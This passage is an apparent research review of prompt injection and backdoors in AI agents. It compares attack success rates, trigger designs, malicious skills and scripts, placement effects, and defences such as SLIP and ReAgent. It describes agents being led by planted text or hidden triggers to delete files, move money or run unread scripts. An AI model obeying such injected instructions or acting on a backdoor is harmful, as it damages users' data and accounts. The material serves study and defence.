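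OpenAI added injection results to the system card of GPT-5.6 in August. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) gives average success rates for indirect attacks of 3.77% for Sol, 3.32% for Terra and 2.94% for Luna, the three versions of the model. Direct attacks succeeded against Sol about 0.05% of the time. OpenAI's averages for indirect attacks fall between the two rates that Guo and colleagues found for GPT-5.6, which were at most 0.6% for one stock message and 20.0% for an attacker with 15 attempts.

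Even a very low rate can matter for skills, because many people install the same skill. If 10,000 agents each encountered an injection once, a 0.2% rate would mean that about 20 carried it out. This estimate is optimistic for skills because the 0.2% comes from a test of indirect injections in general.

Newer models aren't always safer. *INFUSE* (2026), a benchmark of indirect prompt injection, reports attack success rates of 26.3% for GPT-5, 12.6% for GPT-5.4 and 8.4% for the small GPT-5-Nano. VentureBeat reports that on OpenAI's own test of known attacks through connectors, which link a model to outside services, robustness fell from 0.998 for GPT-5.4 to 0.963 for the newer GPT-5.5.

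### Why the results are so far apart

By contrast, *One Skill, Two Masters* (Hao, Min and colleagues, 2026) reports that skills in which the harmful action accompanies something useful to the task caused harm within two runs in about 69% to 96% of cases, across four combinations of agent and model. The models were DeepSeek Pro, Haiku 5.5, GPT-6 Luna and Gemini 3.8 Flash, all newer than those in SKILL-INJECT.

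Much of the gap comes from how the injections are worded. Guo and colleagues trained a model to write injections against GPT-4o, then tested them on GPT-5.4. The injections worked in 10 of 30 cases, while three stock messages in the same places worked in none. The agent, tasks and placement were the same, so only the wording can account for the difference. GPT-5.4's 0.3% rate in the tool-use table is therefore a fair measure of how it handles one familiar message, but not of how often a determined attacker could succeed.

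Hao and colleagues made a similar comparison for skills, using Sonnet 5.5 because it actively inspected added code and refused actions unrelated to the task. They tested three attacks on the same 25 tasks, with two runs each. The weakest attack caused harm in 12.9% of cases, one modelled on SKILL-INJECT in 44.7%, and their own in 71.8%. *SkillSecurer* cites another adapted attack, POISE, that succeeded 89% of the time against GPT-5.2 on 25 tasks from SKILL-INJECT. SKILL-INJECT's original injections succeeded against GPT-5.2 in 18.3% to 30.2% of runs without a policy, though on a larger set of tasks.

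Compliance also depends on whether the injected text is in a skill or in ordinary content. *Domain-Conditioned Safety in Frontier Computer-Using Agents* (2026) tested the same model in both settings. The model resisted all 140 handwritten injections in a browser, but malicious skills could make it carry out harmful instructions during coding tasks. Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4 were both in the test and obeyed such skills at high rates. For Sonnet 4.6, *SkillSecurer* cites rates of 34–57% from other work on skill injections. These experiments show what a malicious skill can do but don't measure how many such skills the public marketplaces contain.

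A model may well have learned to ignore instructions in a web page but not in a skill. Most developers' tests and the eight-agent comparison use web pages, emails and similar material, so their low rates shouldn't be assumed to apply to skills. Sonnet 5 followed none of the injected instructions in Guo and colleagues' coding files. Its successor caused harm in 44.7% of cases when the attack came through a skill, even with the older style of attack. The two experiments differ in other ways too, but a gap this large is hard to explain by the tasks alone.

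The number of runs accounts for a smaller part of the difference. Hao and colleagues count a case as harmful if either of two fresh runs has the harmful effect. They reason that people use a skill many times and that a single success is already a security failure. A two-run rate of 69% would mean a single-run rate of about 44% (1 − √0.31) if the runs were independent, or 69% if the second run always ended like the first. Both rates are far above those that Guo and colleagues found for the best models.

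The studies' criteria for including runs would, if anything, narrow the gap. Guo and colleagues exclude runs in which the agent never read the injection, which raises their percentages. Hao and colleagues include runs in which the agent ignored the altered part of the skill or failed at the user's task. The test of success can also change a result by a few points. *INFUSE* reports an average ASR of 19.6% when a language model judges the runs and 15.4% when fixed rules do.

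Long tasks seem to protect agents somewhat. In the coding experiments of Guo and colleagues, the conditional ASR was 23.8% when the agent had one job and 10.7% when it had four or five in one session. Their main comparison uses the longer sessions, so the same injected message would probably succeed more often against an agent with one short request.

Smaller or cheaper models aren't consistently easier to attack. Luna was the most robust version of GPT-5.6 in OpenAI's tests, but Sol did better than the other versions on the Gray Swan benchmark. In SKILL-INJECT, Haiku 4.5 obeyed less often than Opus 4.5 when there was no policy. Sonnet 5.5, a larger model than Haiku 5.5, caused harm in 71.8% of cases under the strongest attack, compared with 77.9% for Haiku 5.5 on the full set of tasks from SKILL-INJECT. The rates that Hao and colleagues report might still be lower for the best models, because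 Haiku 5.5, GPT-6 Luna and Gemini 3.8 Flash all rank below their makers' flagships. Hao and colleagues didn't try their attack on a flagship from Anthropic, OpenAI or Google, so their results neither confirm nor contradict the near-zero rates of Opus 5.

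## How does a backdoor in an agent wait for its trigger?

An agent with a backdoor can pass any test that lacks the trigger. Most of the injections in the experiments above had no trigger. An attacker can put a backdoor in the model's weights, the agent's system prompt or a skill. The location affects who can plant the backdoor and whether it remains when the user switches to another model.

| Where the backdoor sits | Who can plant it | After a change of model | What an inspector can read |
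|---|---|---|---|
| Model weights | Whoever trains the model or supplies training data | Gone, unless the new model derives from the same weights or data | Nothing, only behaviour shows it |
| System prompt | Whoever writes the prompt, often the builder of a custom agent | Remains, if the new model follows the text | The prompt, if the builder shows it |
| Skill text or scripts | The skill's author, or a thief who takes over the author's account | Remains | Every file in the folder |
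| Model bundled with a skill | The skill's author, or whoever trained the bundled model | Remains, because the bundled model comes with the folder | The code that runs the bundled model, but not the backdoor |

The last row is possible because a skill's script can run a small trained model from the same folder, and nobody can find a backdoor in that model by reading the skill.

### The odds of meeting the trigger

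Suppose a trigger occurs in 1 of 10,000 tasks. A tester who runs the agent on 1,000 randomly chosen tasks has about a 9.5% chance (1 − 0.9999¹⁰⁰⁰) of encountering it at least once. For a 95% chance, the tester would need about 30,000 tasks. An agent that handles a million tasks a month would encounter the trigger about 100 times in that period.

A task that contains the trigger doesn't always set off the backdoor. If only a quarter of such tasks do, the chance that 1,000 tests set it off falls to about 2.5%. If a test does set it off, the tester must still notice what the agent did.

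This calculation assumes that the tests resemble real use. A team that tests only in English will never activate a trigger that requires a request in Arabic. An attacker can also pick a trigger that never occurs in ordinary work and supply it later, for instance in a web page that the agent will read. Running additional random tests doesn't help against either kind of trigger.

### Backdoors in the weights

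*Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents* (Huang, Puri and colleagues, 2026) considers an attacker who publishes an open-weight model, one that anybody can download and run, with a backdoor trained into it. The triggers were the user's location, the user's network address range, the language of the request, and a formal, bureaucratic writing style. The location and the address appeared in the agent's system prompt as ordinary facts about the user. A location trigger might never fire for a company with offices in one city but would fire on every request from a customer elsewhere.

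Huang and colleagues trained backdoors into versions of Qwen3-8B, a small open model. When the trigger was present, the agent took a harmful action such as deleting a file, changing a password or transferring money. In simulated office, banking and everyday tasks, the backdoors worked in nearly 100% of the tasks with the trigger and in none without it. Most versions stayed about as good at ordinary tasks as before, but the training damaged six so badly that they completed at most 8% of them, which any tester would notice.

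#### What further training removes

The user of such a model doesn't know the trigger and so can't train the model to ignore it. Huang and colleagues tested an indirect method. The defender first trains a second backdoor into the model, with a trigger the defender chooses, and then trains that backdoor away using examples in which its trigger appears and the agent behaves properly. The defender hopes this also removes the unknown backdoor.

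In 115 experiments, the first step alone erased about 56% of the original backdoors. Of the others, 15 survived intact and 10 in part. In another 19, the original trigger still worked but set off the action of the defender's backdoor. These three counts add up to 44 experiments, or 38% of 115, but the paper gives the remainder as 44%. Either the breakdown omits some experiments or the percentages are based on a smaller total.

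The second step, which came in two versions, removed nearly all that was left of the backdoor. In the first version, the model learned to do the user's task as if the trigger weren't there, and the original backdoor's success rate fell below 5% in 21 of 22 runs. In the other, the model learned to point out the trigger, decline the harmful action and carry on, and the rate fell below 5% in 14 of 18 runs. The first version lowered the success rate on ordinary tasks by about four percentage points.

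Not all further training has this effect. In *Your Agent Can Defend Itself against Backdoor Attacks*, Li, Liang and colleagues (2025) took a database agent with a backdoor and trained it further on up to 3,000 samples of general conversation. The backdoor still worked 93% to 98% of the time. The training may have left the relevant behaviour untouched because general conversation contains neither triggers nor database work, whereas the defenders' examples in the other experiment came from the same kinds of task as the attack. This explanation is likely but not certain, because the two studies also used different models and different attacks.

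Huang and colleagues found that, after the first step, the original backdoor never survived intact if both triggers were of the same type, such as two languages. A defender can't use this deliberately without knowing what type of trigger the attacker chose, though planting several backdoors of different types might be worth testing.

An attacker can also plant several backdoors in the same model. When there were two to four, the first step erased only 28 of 78 (about 36%), but the second step still cleared the original backdoors in 19 of 21 cases. If the defender knew one of the attacker's triggers and trained it away directly, the other backdoors succeeded less than 5% of the time in 52 of 60 checks (87%). Removing the backdoor with the network-address trigger helped least against the others.

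These are good results for a defence that needs no knowledge of the attack, but they come from one model with 8 billion parameters and one set of simulated tasks. Huang and colleagues could test whether the backdoor was gone because they had chosen the trigger. A company that applied the method to a downloaded model wouldn't know the trigger, so it couldn't tell whether the model had ever had a backdoor or whether the method had removed it.

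The researchers also estimated which words each layer of a treated model was pushing it towards. Words connected with the old trigger were still among the top candidates in the middle layers, although the model now answered normally. Huang and colleagues interpret this as leftover awareness of the trigger. But before treatment, such words were also prominent when the model received a harmless network address, so their presence doesn't prove that the treated model recognises the trigger.

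A backdoor in the weights can also let injections get past defences that stop ordinary ones. Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) report in *Backdoor-Powered Prompt Injection Attacks Nullify Defense Methods* that safety training cut the success rate of injections without the trigger to 0.4% or less in three small backdoored models. The models still followed injections containing the trigger in at least 96% of phishing tests.

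### Backdoors in plans, memory and tool results

An agent contains more than a model, and an attacker may be able to reach its other parts. Feng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *BackdoorAgent*, divide an agent's work into planning, memory and tool use. At step *t* the agent produces a plan *p*ₜ, retrieves material *m*ₜ from memory and receives a tool result *o*ₜ. All three then become part of what the model reads at the next step:

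*x*ₜ₊₁ = *x*ₜ ∪ {*p*ₜ, *m*ₜ, *o*ₜ}

Here *x*ₜ is the text visible to the model. If a trigger enters through any of the three, it stays in the text and can influence later steps. For example, a poisoned note in memory might change the next plan, which might then lead to a harmful tool call.

Feng and colleagues compared the three entry points by replacing one part of the agent at a time with a version the attacker controlled. They ran seven published attacks on four kinds of agent and recorded every plan, retrieval and tool result. The backdoors made a question-answering agent give wrong answers, a coding agent take destructive actions such as deleting a database, a shopping agent buy the wrong item, and a driving agent make unsafe moves such as stopping suddenly. The table gives the average attack success rate (ASR) in percent for each model family, counting only runs with the trigger.

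| Model family | Planning | Memory | Tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT | 43.6 | 78.0 | 60.3 |
| Claude | 10.4 | 54.8 | 23.1 |
| Gemini | 39.5 | 75.4 | 49.0 |
| Qwen | 35.4 | 55.5 | 54.5 |
| DeepSeek | 27.8 | 38.9 | 42.2 |

Memory was the most vulnerable part in every model family except DeepSeek. The GPT figures are average success rates, although the paper's abstract presents them as the share of attacks in which the trigger persisted. They don't measure how many steps a trigger lasted.

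The averages also depend heavily on which attacks represent each part. For the GPT models, the planning figure comes from a single attack, BadChain, on three of the four agents. The tools figure combines two attacks, which succeeded 79.0% and 4.3% of the time in coding tasks with GPT-5-mini. The averages exclude the shopping agent, whose results were erratic. BadChain succeeded against Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 1.0% of coding runs but in 97.4% of shopping runs. The table is therefore weak evidence that memory is inherently the easiest target, though it shows that attackers can succeed without changing the model.

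On open models, BadChain succeeded in over 90% of the driving agent's runs, compared with 12% to 22% in question answering and coding. Feng and colleagues attribute the higher rate in driving to errors that build up, since each wrong manoeuvre changes the situation the agent faces next.

Task scores often did not reveal the backdoor. In one set of coding runs with GPT-4o-mini, the backdoor worked 98.0% of the time, yet the agent still solved 56.7% of its tasks, compared with 59.0% without an attack. A tester who happened to include the trigger but checked only whether the code worked would probably have seen nothing unusual. Tests for backdoors therefore have to examine the agent's actions as well as its results.

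Some detectors for stand-alone models look for words that the model produces with suspiciously high probability, which can be a sign of a trained response to a trigger. Feng and colleagues tried this on their agents. The words the attacker wanted had higher probabilities on average, but the difference was small and varied between tasks. In an agent, a lot of normal text may separate the trigger from the harmful step.

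### Backdoors in a hidden prompt

Many custom agents consist of somebody else's model and a system prompt that the builder keeps secret to protect their work. A dishonest builder can add a conditional instruction to that prompt. In *SLIP*, Wu, Wen and colleagues (2025) studied such backdoors from the position of a user who can message the agent but can't see its prompt.

The agents in the main tests sorted texts, for example by sentiment or topic. In three attacks, a hidden instruction made the model give the attacker's chosen label whenever the text contained the trigger, which was a word, a type of sentence or a certain meaning. A fourth attack added a false step to the model's reasoning. Across GPT-3.5-turbo, DeepSeek-V3 and Claude-3, the attacks succeeded 90.2% of the time on average. The word trigger worked almost every time on all three models, which supports the expectation that a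 backdoor in a prompt can keep working after the model is changed.

Asking the model to reason step by step hardly helped, as the attack's average success rate only fell to 85.0%. Wu and colleagues attribute this to how the model treats the trigger. When they asked a model with a backdoor to rate how strongly the trigger was related to each label, it consistently rated the trigger as fitting the attacker's label, even if the two were unrelated.

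Their defence, also called SLIP, uses these odd ratings. The user adds instructions that make the model pick out the key phrases in the text and score each one from 0 to 100. When the labels are negative and positive, scores below 50 mean negative. The model then discards scores far from the average and uses the average of the rest to choose the label. In an invented example, a favourable review contains two phrases that score 70 and 65 and a trigger that scores 5. The average of all three is about 47, so the review would count as negative. Once the model discards the trigger's score, the average is 67.5 and the review counts as positive.

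SLIP reduced the average attack success rate from 90.2% to 25.1%, while accuracy on clean texts rose slightly, from 84.0% to 87.2%. Without worked examples in its instructions, SLIP reduced the attack success rate to 21.1%, but accuracy on clean texts fell to 75.3%. The sentence-type triggers were the hardest to stop and still succeeded in about 40% to 60% of cases. Wu and colleagues think this is because these attacks also shortened the texts, which left fewer useful phrases to outweigh the trigger.

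On multiple-choice questions, the success rate fell from 70.3% to 18.5%. The method needs a fixed list of possible answers to score the phrases against. Wu and colleagues say that using it for open-ended writing requires further work. None of their tests involved tools, so the results don't show whether a similar method could stop an agent from sending or deleting a file.

### Backdoors in skills

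In a skill, the backdoor can be in the instructions, the scripts or both. Feng, Ding and colleagues (2026) report in *SkillTrojan* that harmful code hidden in skills ran in 26.7% to 97.2% of database queries containing the trigger, depending on which of nine unmodified models the agent used. On ordinary queries, seven of the nine models were more accurate with these skills than without any skills.

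The range across models means that a skill's backdoor can still work after a change of model, but may become much more or less reliable. The gain in accuracy would have given anyone who tested the skill on ordinary queries good reason to keep it. To find the backdoor, an inspector would have to read the scripts as well as SKILL.md and work out what the code does.

### Comparing the agent's actions with the request

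A defender who can't find the trigger can still watch for its effects. Li, Liang and colleagues built ReAgent, a defence that checks for contradictions between what the user asked for, what the agent planned and what it did. It suits agents that write a short "thought" before each action.

ReAgent uses the agent's own model to make two checks, even though that model contains the backdoor. At each step, the model checks whether the action fits the thought. If the agent writes that it needs to find a file and then deletes a folder, the two don't match. After the task, the model reconstructs the user's request from the thoughts alone and compares the result with the real request. An attacker can try to pass the first check by including the harmful action in the thoughts, but then the reconstructed request may not match the real one.

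Li, Liang and colleagues tested ReAgent on agents built on GPT-3.5-Turbo, Mistral-7B and Llama3-8B. The backdoors made the agents delete text files, delete database rows or always buy one brand of shoe. The table compares ReAgent with rephrasing, in which the agent rewords the request before starting, to try to remove the trigger. An attack counts as successful if the harmful behaviour escapes detection. The ranges cover all three models and both kinds of backdoor, with and without the harmful plan in the thoughts.

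| Task | ASR with rephrasing | ASR with ReAgent | ReAgent's false positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operating system | 46–90% | 24–47% | 3–6% |
| Database | 97–99% | 2–33% | 5–10% |
| Online shopping | 84–98% | 10–48% | 12–24% |

On GPT-4o, the strongest model tested, ReAgent let through 12% of attacks in the operating-system task, with a false positive rate of 6%. In one comparison, asking the model to explain each judgment lowered the false positive rate from 38% to 6% and the attack success rate from 14% to 10%.

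The false positives come from small differences in wording. If the user asks for something below $40 and the reconstructed request mentions only "my price range", the model may treat this as a contradiction. Li, Liang and colleagues also acknowledge that ReAgent has trouble with harmful actions that fit the request. If a user asks for sneakers and gets a particular brand, the result matches the request, and only a comparison with an agent without the backdoor would show that the backdoor had determined the choice.

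ReAgent's second check can also come too late to stop attacks that can't be undone. If the agent openly plans to delete the rows and then deletes them, its action matches its thought, and ReAgent may flag the attack only after the rows are gone.

False alarms would also be a serious burden if the trigger is rare. At a false positive rate of 5%, 10,000 tasks would produce about 500 false alarms, even if only one task contained the trigger. Someone who had dismissed several hundred false alarms might well dismiss the real one too. The triggers in these experiments were common words such as "update", which a tester would soon have encountered anyway. The results therefore measure detection once a backdoor is active and give little indication of how long one could stay hidden.

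### Conditional injections

An injection in a web page or an email can also wait for a condition, even when the model, the prompt and the skills contain no backdoor. *The Devil is in the Context* classifies indirect prompt injections along nine dimensions, one of which is whether they wait for a condition.

| Dimension | Possible categories |
|---|---|
| Source label | From a source the system treats as untrusted, or as trusted |
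| Fragmentation | In one piece, or spread over several inputs |
| Presentation visibility | Visible to the user, or hidden |
| Instruction interpretability | Readable as it stands, or only after decoding or translation |
| Conditionality | Unconditional, or dependent on a stated condition |
| Agent state modification | No lasting change to the agent, or a change to its memory, skills or settings |
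| Topic relation | Unrelated to the user's task, or on the same topic |
| Intended effect | Changes which actions the agent takes, or only their content |
| Original-task completion | Disrupts the user's task, or leaves it intact |

The trigger can depend on the user's request, the user's identity or the state of the system. For example, an instruction in an invoice might apply only if the user asks the agent to pay the invoice. A request for a summary would not activate the instruction, but a request for payment later in the same session would.

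Under this definition, a backdoor written into a skill's text is a conditional injection from a source the user chose to trust. A backdoor in the model's weights falls outside the definition because it has no written condition. Whether an instruction waits for a trigger is also separate from whether its effects persist. An instruction can wait for a trigger within a single session, or it can change the agent's memory immediately.

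Two of the six real attacks that the paper classifies were conditional. In one, a document made Microsoft's Copilot ask whether its summary had been helpful, and either a positive or a negative reply from the user caused Copilot to store a harmful instruction in its long-term memory. A tester who answered the question would have activated the attack at the first attempt. A conditional attack is only hard to find by testing if its condition is rare or is something the tester doesn't try.

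Some defences test the agent with the user's task masked, or give it a task with a known answer, to see whether injected text changes its behaviour. A conditional injection stays inactive during these tests if the substitute task doesn't meet its condition.

Standard benchmarks seldom reveal this gap. Most of the nine the researchers examined contain mainly unconditional attacks. Conditional attacks appear mostly in benchmarks built to study them, such as Trojan Hippo, in which instructions stored in memory stay inactive until a related request in a later session. Combinations are even rarer, and 19 of the 144 possible pairs of categories from different dimensions appeared in none of the benchmarks.

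The researchers also took 40 attacks from AgentDojo, none of which had succeeded against GPT-5.6 Luna, and had a model rewrite each one to be conditional. Seven of the 40 rewritten attacks (17.5%) succeeded. Eight succeeded when the agent was protected by MELON, a defence that compares the agent's behaviour with and without the user's task. The rewriting also kept the attacks on the user's topic and limited them to changing the content of the agent's actions, so it is unclear from this experiment how much of the increase came from the condition.

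## Does the place of an instruction change whether the agent obeys it?

GPT-5.4 obeyed an injected instruction to list every file in a project 86% of the time when the instruction was in a README file, but only 30% of the time when it was in a data file. Both figures come from Guo and colleagues' comparison of eight agents, which they designed mainly to study placement. They use the word "surface" for each kind of place an agent reads from. Their 30 tasks contain 36 surfaces: 19 kinds of file in coding projects, 13 places in the tool-use tasks (such as web pages, hotel reviews and the notes on bank transfers), and four office apps in the workflow tasks.

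They describe an injection as a pair

*I* = (*c*, *ℓ*), with *ℓ* = (*s*, *p*)

where *c* is the content of the message and *ℓ* its location, made up of a surface *s* and a position *p* at the start, middle or end of that surface. For each harmful goal, they kept *c* fixed, changed only *ℓ* and measured the conditional ASR. They also tried to use only surfaces that agents would read. For the coding tasks, they ran each task three times without an attack and kept only the files that the agent had opened in all three runs.

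### Documentation, code and data

The table shows how often GPT-5.4 carried out each of the seven coding goals, in percent, depending on where it read the instruction.

| Goal of the injected instruction | README | TODO | Code file | Data file |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| List every file in the project | 86 | 61 | 19 | 30 |
| Write an insecure database query | 79 | 59 | 11 | 28 |
| Copy the list of user accounts | 17 | 0 | 2 | 5 |
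| Write code that favours some groups of applicants | 0 | 4 | 10 | 5 |
| Turn an administrator's command into a destructive one | 0 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Delete the list of user accounts | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Open an attacker's web page and follow its instructions | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

On average, GPT-5.4 followed the instruction 2.6 times as often when it was in one of the two documentation files as when it was in a code or data file. Almost all of this difference comes from the first two goals. For the other five, the simple average of the success rates in the table is 2.1% for documentation and 2.6% for code and data. The biased-code goal succeeded more often when the instruction was in a code file than when it was in the README.

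GPT-5.4 may have followed the README's instructions to list files and add a database query because they looked like steps a project might reasonably ask for, whereas deleting the computer's account list is suspicious anywhere. This doesn't explain the whole table, since writing biased code is also a programming task, and the instruction to do it failed every time in the README.

The users' requests may have added to the effect. Each coding request began by telling the agent to skim the project's relevant files, including any documentation, before starting work, which gave the agent some reason to take the documentation seriously. The README and TODO files also sat at the top of the project and so appeared to apply to all of it, while the code and data files belonged to individual subtasks. The experiment doesn't separate the effect of file type from these other differences.

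Guo and colleagues call this pattern the "trust region effect" because agents behave as if they trusted some parts of their surroundings more than others. They acknowledge that they infer this trust from behaviour and have not measured anything inside the model that corresponds to it. The way attacks fail is consistent with this idea. In the tool-use tasks, GPT-4o ignored the message in 81.3% of its failures, and GPT-5.4, as reported above, also ignored it more often than it refused. If models usually recognised the message as an attack, the type of file should matter less, because the message is the same everywhere. But a model might also ignore a message because it seems irrelevant, which isn't quite the same as distrusting it. The researchers didn't publish this breakdown of failures for the coding tasks, where the difference between surfaces was largest.

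### Other surfaces and other agents

In the workflow tasks, GPT-5.4 obeyed much less often, but the instruction's location still made some difference. An attack meant to copy a phishing notice into the team's documents succeeded 23% of the time from a reviewer's comment on GitHub, 17% from a Slack message and 9% from a page in the Confluence wiki. None of the five workflow attacks worked from a Jira ticket, and the one meant to send out data failed in all four apps.

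The detailed results for the tool-use tasks are for GPT-4o, because GPT-5.4 almost never obeyed on them. Instructions in web pages and reviews were the most effective, with rates of 55% to 64% depending on the group of goals. The rates were 19% to 36% for emails and 13% to 50% for documents on a cloud drive.

This order doesn't hold for every agent. Gemini 3.1 Pro was more vulnerable to cloud documents and calendar entries than to the web pages and reviews that worked best on GPT-4o. Like GPT-5.4, GPT-5-mini and Grok 4.6 followed instructions in documentation more readily than those in code or data. Gemini 3.1 Pro opened the README and TODO so rarely that its rates for them are unreliable. GPT-5.6, Opus 5 and Sonnet 5 obeyed so rarely that the comparison isn't enough to tell whether placement matters for them. It might still matter when the message is more persuasive than the stock one.

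Guo and colleagues also tested how well the pattern carries over to new cases. They ranked the tool-use surfaces by success rate in one set of runs and applied the ranking to another, always with the stock message at the end of the surface. On user tasks that hadn't contributed to the ranking, moving the message from a random surface to the highest-ranked one available raised the success rate with GPT-4o from 38.8% to 77.1%. On harmful goals that hadn't contributed to the ranking, the rate rose only from 25.6% to 34.7%. The test sets were small, with 24 and 30 cases, but the difference fits the coding results, in which the best surface also depended on the goal.

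The pattern is hard to predict without such measurements. When the researchers asked GPT-5.4 to choose the most effective placement for each tool-use case, its first choice succeeded 42% of the time, compared with 53% for the fixed ranking. GPT-5.4 sometimes chose better than the ranking in the workflow tasks, and the two did about equally well in the coding tasks. Defenders will probably also find it hard to guess which surfaces need the most protection.

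### Prompts and tool descriptions

Every surface so far contains material that the agent reads while working. For comparison, Guo and colleagues also put the coding injections at the end of the user's request and in the description of the tool that runs commands, two places that normally hold instructions. An attacker who can only alter files or web pages has no access to either place, so neither is counted among the 36 surfaces.

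GPT-5.4 obeyed far more often. It carried out the first four goals in the table in 97% to 100% of runs, whether the instruction was in the request or in the tool description. It deleted the list of user accounts in about two-thirds of runs, although it had never done so after reading the instruction in a file. It changed the administrator's command in 67% of runs when the instruction was in the request and in all runs when it was in the tool description. It opened the attacker's web page in at most 3% of runs.

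GPT-5.4 could therefore carry out the deletion and didn't always consider it too dangerous. It resisted every time the instruction was in a file, but that depended on the placement. Developers would partly want an agent to be more willing to follow the user's request, since it should give the user's wishes more weight than a stranger's file. The result for the tool description is more worrying, because many agents load tools that outsiders wrote.

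### A sentence in a skill's description

The model receives skill descriptions and tool descriptions as part of its standing instructions, before the agent opens any file. Li and colleagues therefore argue that a reviewer who studies a skill's body but skims its header is focusing on the less important part of the file.

In SKILL-INJECT, Schmotz and colleagues tested the header's influence. In one condition, the attacker could add an instruction only to the body of SKILL.md. In the other, the attacker could also add a sentence to the description in the header. The table shows the percentage of cases in which agents carried out the instruction, averaged over GPT-5.2-Codex, GPT-5.1-Codex-Mini and Opus 4.5. As before, a high rate under the permitting policy is the correct result.

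| Policy | Body only | Body and description | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 46.8 | 64.5 | 17.7 |
| Forbidding | 26.1 | 43.7 | 17.6 |
| Permitting | 43.1 | 50.1 | 7.0 |
| Average | 38.7 | 52.8 | 14.1 |

The paper's text gives smaller differences than its table, with an average of 10.6 points, 16.8 under the forbidding policy and 4.7 under the permitting one. The table is the better source, because its body-only figures under both policies equal the averages for the same three models in the paper's full results. Schmotz and colleagues conclude that the extra sentence helped most when a policy forbade the action, but in the table it helped just as much when there was no policy.

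For these three models, the forbidding policy lowered the rate from 46.8% to 26.1%, but the sentence in the description raised it again to 43.7%, cancelling most of the policy's protection.

Schmotz and colleagues suggest that the description makes the action look like a normal part of the skill before the model considers the warning, but their experiment doesn't test this explanation. It also doesn't show that the description is a better place for an injection than the body, because the attacker kept the injection in the body and added a sentence to the description. The agent may have been more willing to act because it read the idea twice. Testing the sentence in the description alone would separate the two possibilities, and so would testing two sentences in the body. Until someone runs such a test, Li and colleagues' claim that the body matters less is plausible but unproven. The tool-description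 results support it, though they come from a different kind of text and a different model.

### Instructions moved into a script

An attacker can also put the harmful steps in a script in the skill's folder, so that SKILL.md only tells the agent to run it. Schmotz and colleagues compared this with attacks that spell out the steps in SKILL.md. For context-dependent injections, the script version succeeded 71.8% of the time and the SKILL.md version 53.8%. For obvious injections, the rates were 62.8% and 53.7%.

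Here too, the prose and the table disagree. According to the prose, scripts raised the success rate by more than 30 points on average, but the table shows increases of only 18 and 9 points. The table's four rates also appear later in the prose, so the figure of 30 is probably a leftover or a mistake.

Agents often ran such scripts without reading them. Schmotz and colleagues think that models have learned to recognise harmful code when it appears in their input, and that they trust executable files more because they don't always inspect them. Some written attacks may also have failed because the agent made a mistake, since carrying out five written steps correctly is harder than running one script. The comparison doesn't distinguish between agents that declined and agents that tried and failed.

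Whether an instruction is in a README or a data file, the model sees the same words, and the result depends on how it responds to them. But the model may run a script after seeing only a filename and a plausible reason to run it. Even a model with perfect judgment about everything it read could therefore cause harm by running files it hadn't read.

### Start, middle or end

In Guo and colleagues' experiments, an instruction's position within a text had a smaller effect than the choice of surface. The table gives the conditional attack success rate (ASR) in percent.

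| Domain | Model | Start | Middle | End |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | GPT-5.4 | 12.6 | 11.1 | 13.0 |
| Workflow | GPT-5.4 | 2.3 | 3.3 | 5.7 |
| Tool use | GPT-4o | 39.5 | 40.1 | 51.2 |

Injections at the end were the most effective in all three domains, and the researchers call this position consistently more effective. In coding, though, the end beat the start by only 0.4 points, which could easily be chance. In workflow tasks, the rate more than doubled from start to end but stayed low at every position. Only tool use showed a large difference between positions at high rates, and that result comes from GPT-4o, a 2024 model that several newer generations have replaced. GPT-5.4 obeyed too few injections in the tool-use tasks for a comparison of positions.

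Guo and colleagues say the pattern is consistent with a recency effect, in which text closer to the model's next action has more influence. An agent usually decides what to do next right after reading a tool result, so the end of that result is the most recent text in its context window.

*ToolHazard* (Mou, Yang and colleagues, 2026) found a similar pattern in simulated services, where injections succeeded more often in later fields of a tool result. Language models generated 28 of these services, such as a hospital billing system and a railway booking system, with 512 tools and 87 tasks that took about 16 steps on average. Outsiders can write in some fields of a tool result, such as comments. The researchers put the injection in the last such field, in their second choice of field, or in a random one.

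Attacks also succeeded substantially more often when tools returned free-form text than when they returned JSON or YAML, which label each piece of data. Mou and colleagues suggest that the labels help the model identify where data begins and ends, making it less likely to treat injected text as a command. If they are right, a skill's body is a favourable place for an attack because it is all free-form text. However, they tested tool results, not skills, and a skill's body would contain commands whatever its format.

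Neither study that looked at file length found that it had a clear effect on obedience. Across 15 files in the coding tasks, Guo and colleagues found that attacks tended to succeed slightly less often in longer files (a rank correlation of −0.34), but this could be chance (*p* = 0.22). In SKILL-INJECT, attacks succeeded most often in the two longest skills, at about 45%, and never in four of the five shortest. They also never succeeded in another long skill, which had about 87,000 characters. Each skill received different injections, so these rates reflect the injections as much as the length.

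### Does the line number matter in a skill?

Schmotz and colleagues draw a stronger conclusion, that the injection's position in the skill file is the main source of variation in success and the user's task has little effect. To test position, they placed each of 36 obvious injections at five different lines of the same skill, kept the task the same, and counted how many succeeded at least once in the five runs.

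The table compares these results with the success rate in a single run. The last column gives the calculated chance of at least one success in five independent runs, 1 − (1 − *p*)⁵, assuming every injection has the average success rate *p*. All figures are percentages.

| Model | Single run | At least one of five lines | Five independent runs (calculated) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 42.7 | 61.1 | 94 |
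| GPT-5.1-Codex-Mini | 68.3 | 75.0 | >99 |
| GPT-5.2 | 18.3 | 38.9 | 64 |
| Sonnet 4.5 | 46.3 | 66.7 | 96 |
| Opus 4.5 | 15.9 | 19.4 | 58 |
| Haiku 4.5 | 8.5 | 8.3 | 36 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 62.2 | 72.2 | 99 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 42.7 | 63.9 | 94 |

For seven of the eight models, more injections succeeded when they were tried at five different lines than in a single run. But five attempts would normally produce more successes than one even at the same line, because agents don't behave identically every time. The researchers didn't include a control that ran each injection five times at the same line, so the result doesn't show that position was responsible.

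For GPT-5.2, for example, the single-run rate was 18.3%. Through luck alone, five independent attempts at that rate would succeed at least once in about 64% of cases, well above the observed rate of 38.9% for the five lines.

Position may still matter, because the calculation assumes that all injections are equally likely to work, and they evidently aren't. If some injections always succeeded against GPT-5.2 and the rest always failed, five attempts would give the same 18.3% as one. The actual figure lies between these two extremes, so either ordinary variation between runs or a real effect of position could have produced it. The size of the increase is also uncertain, because the single-run rate covers 82 injections and the five-line test only 36.

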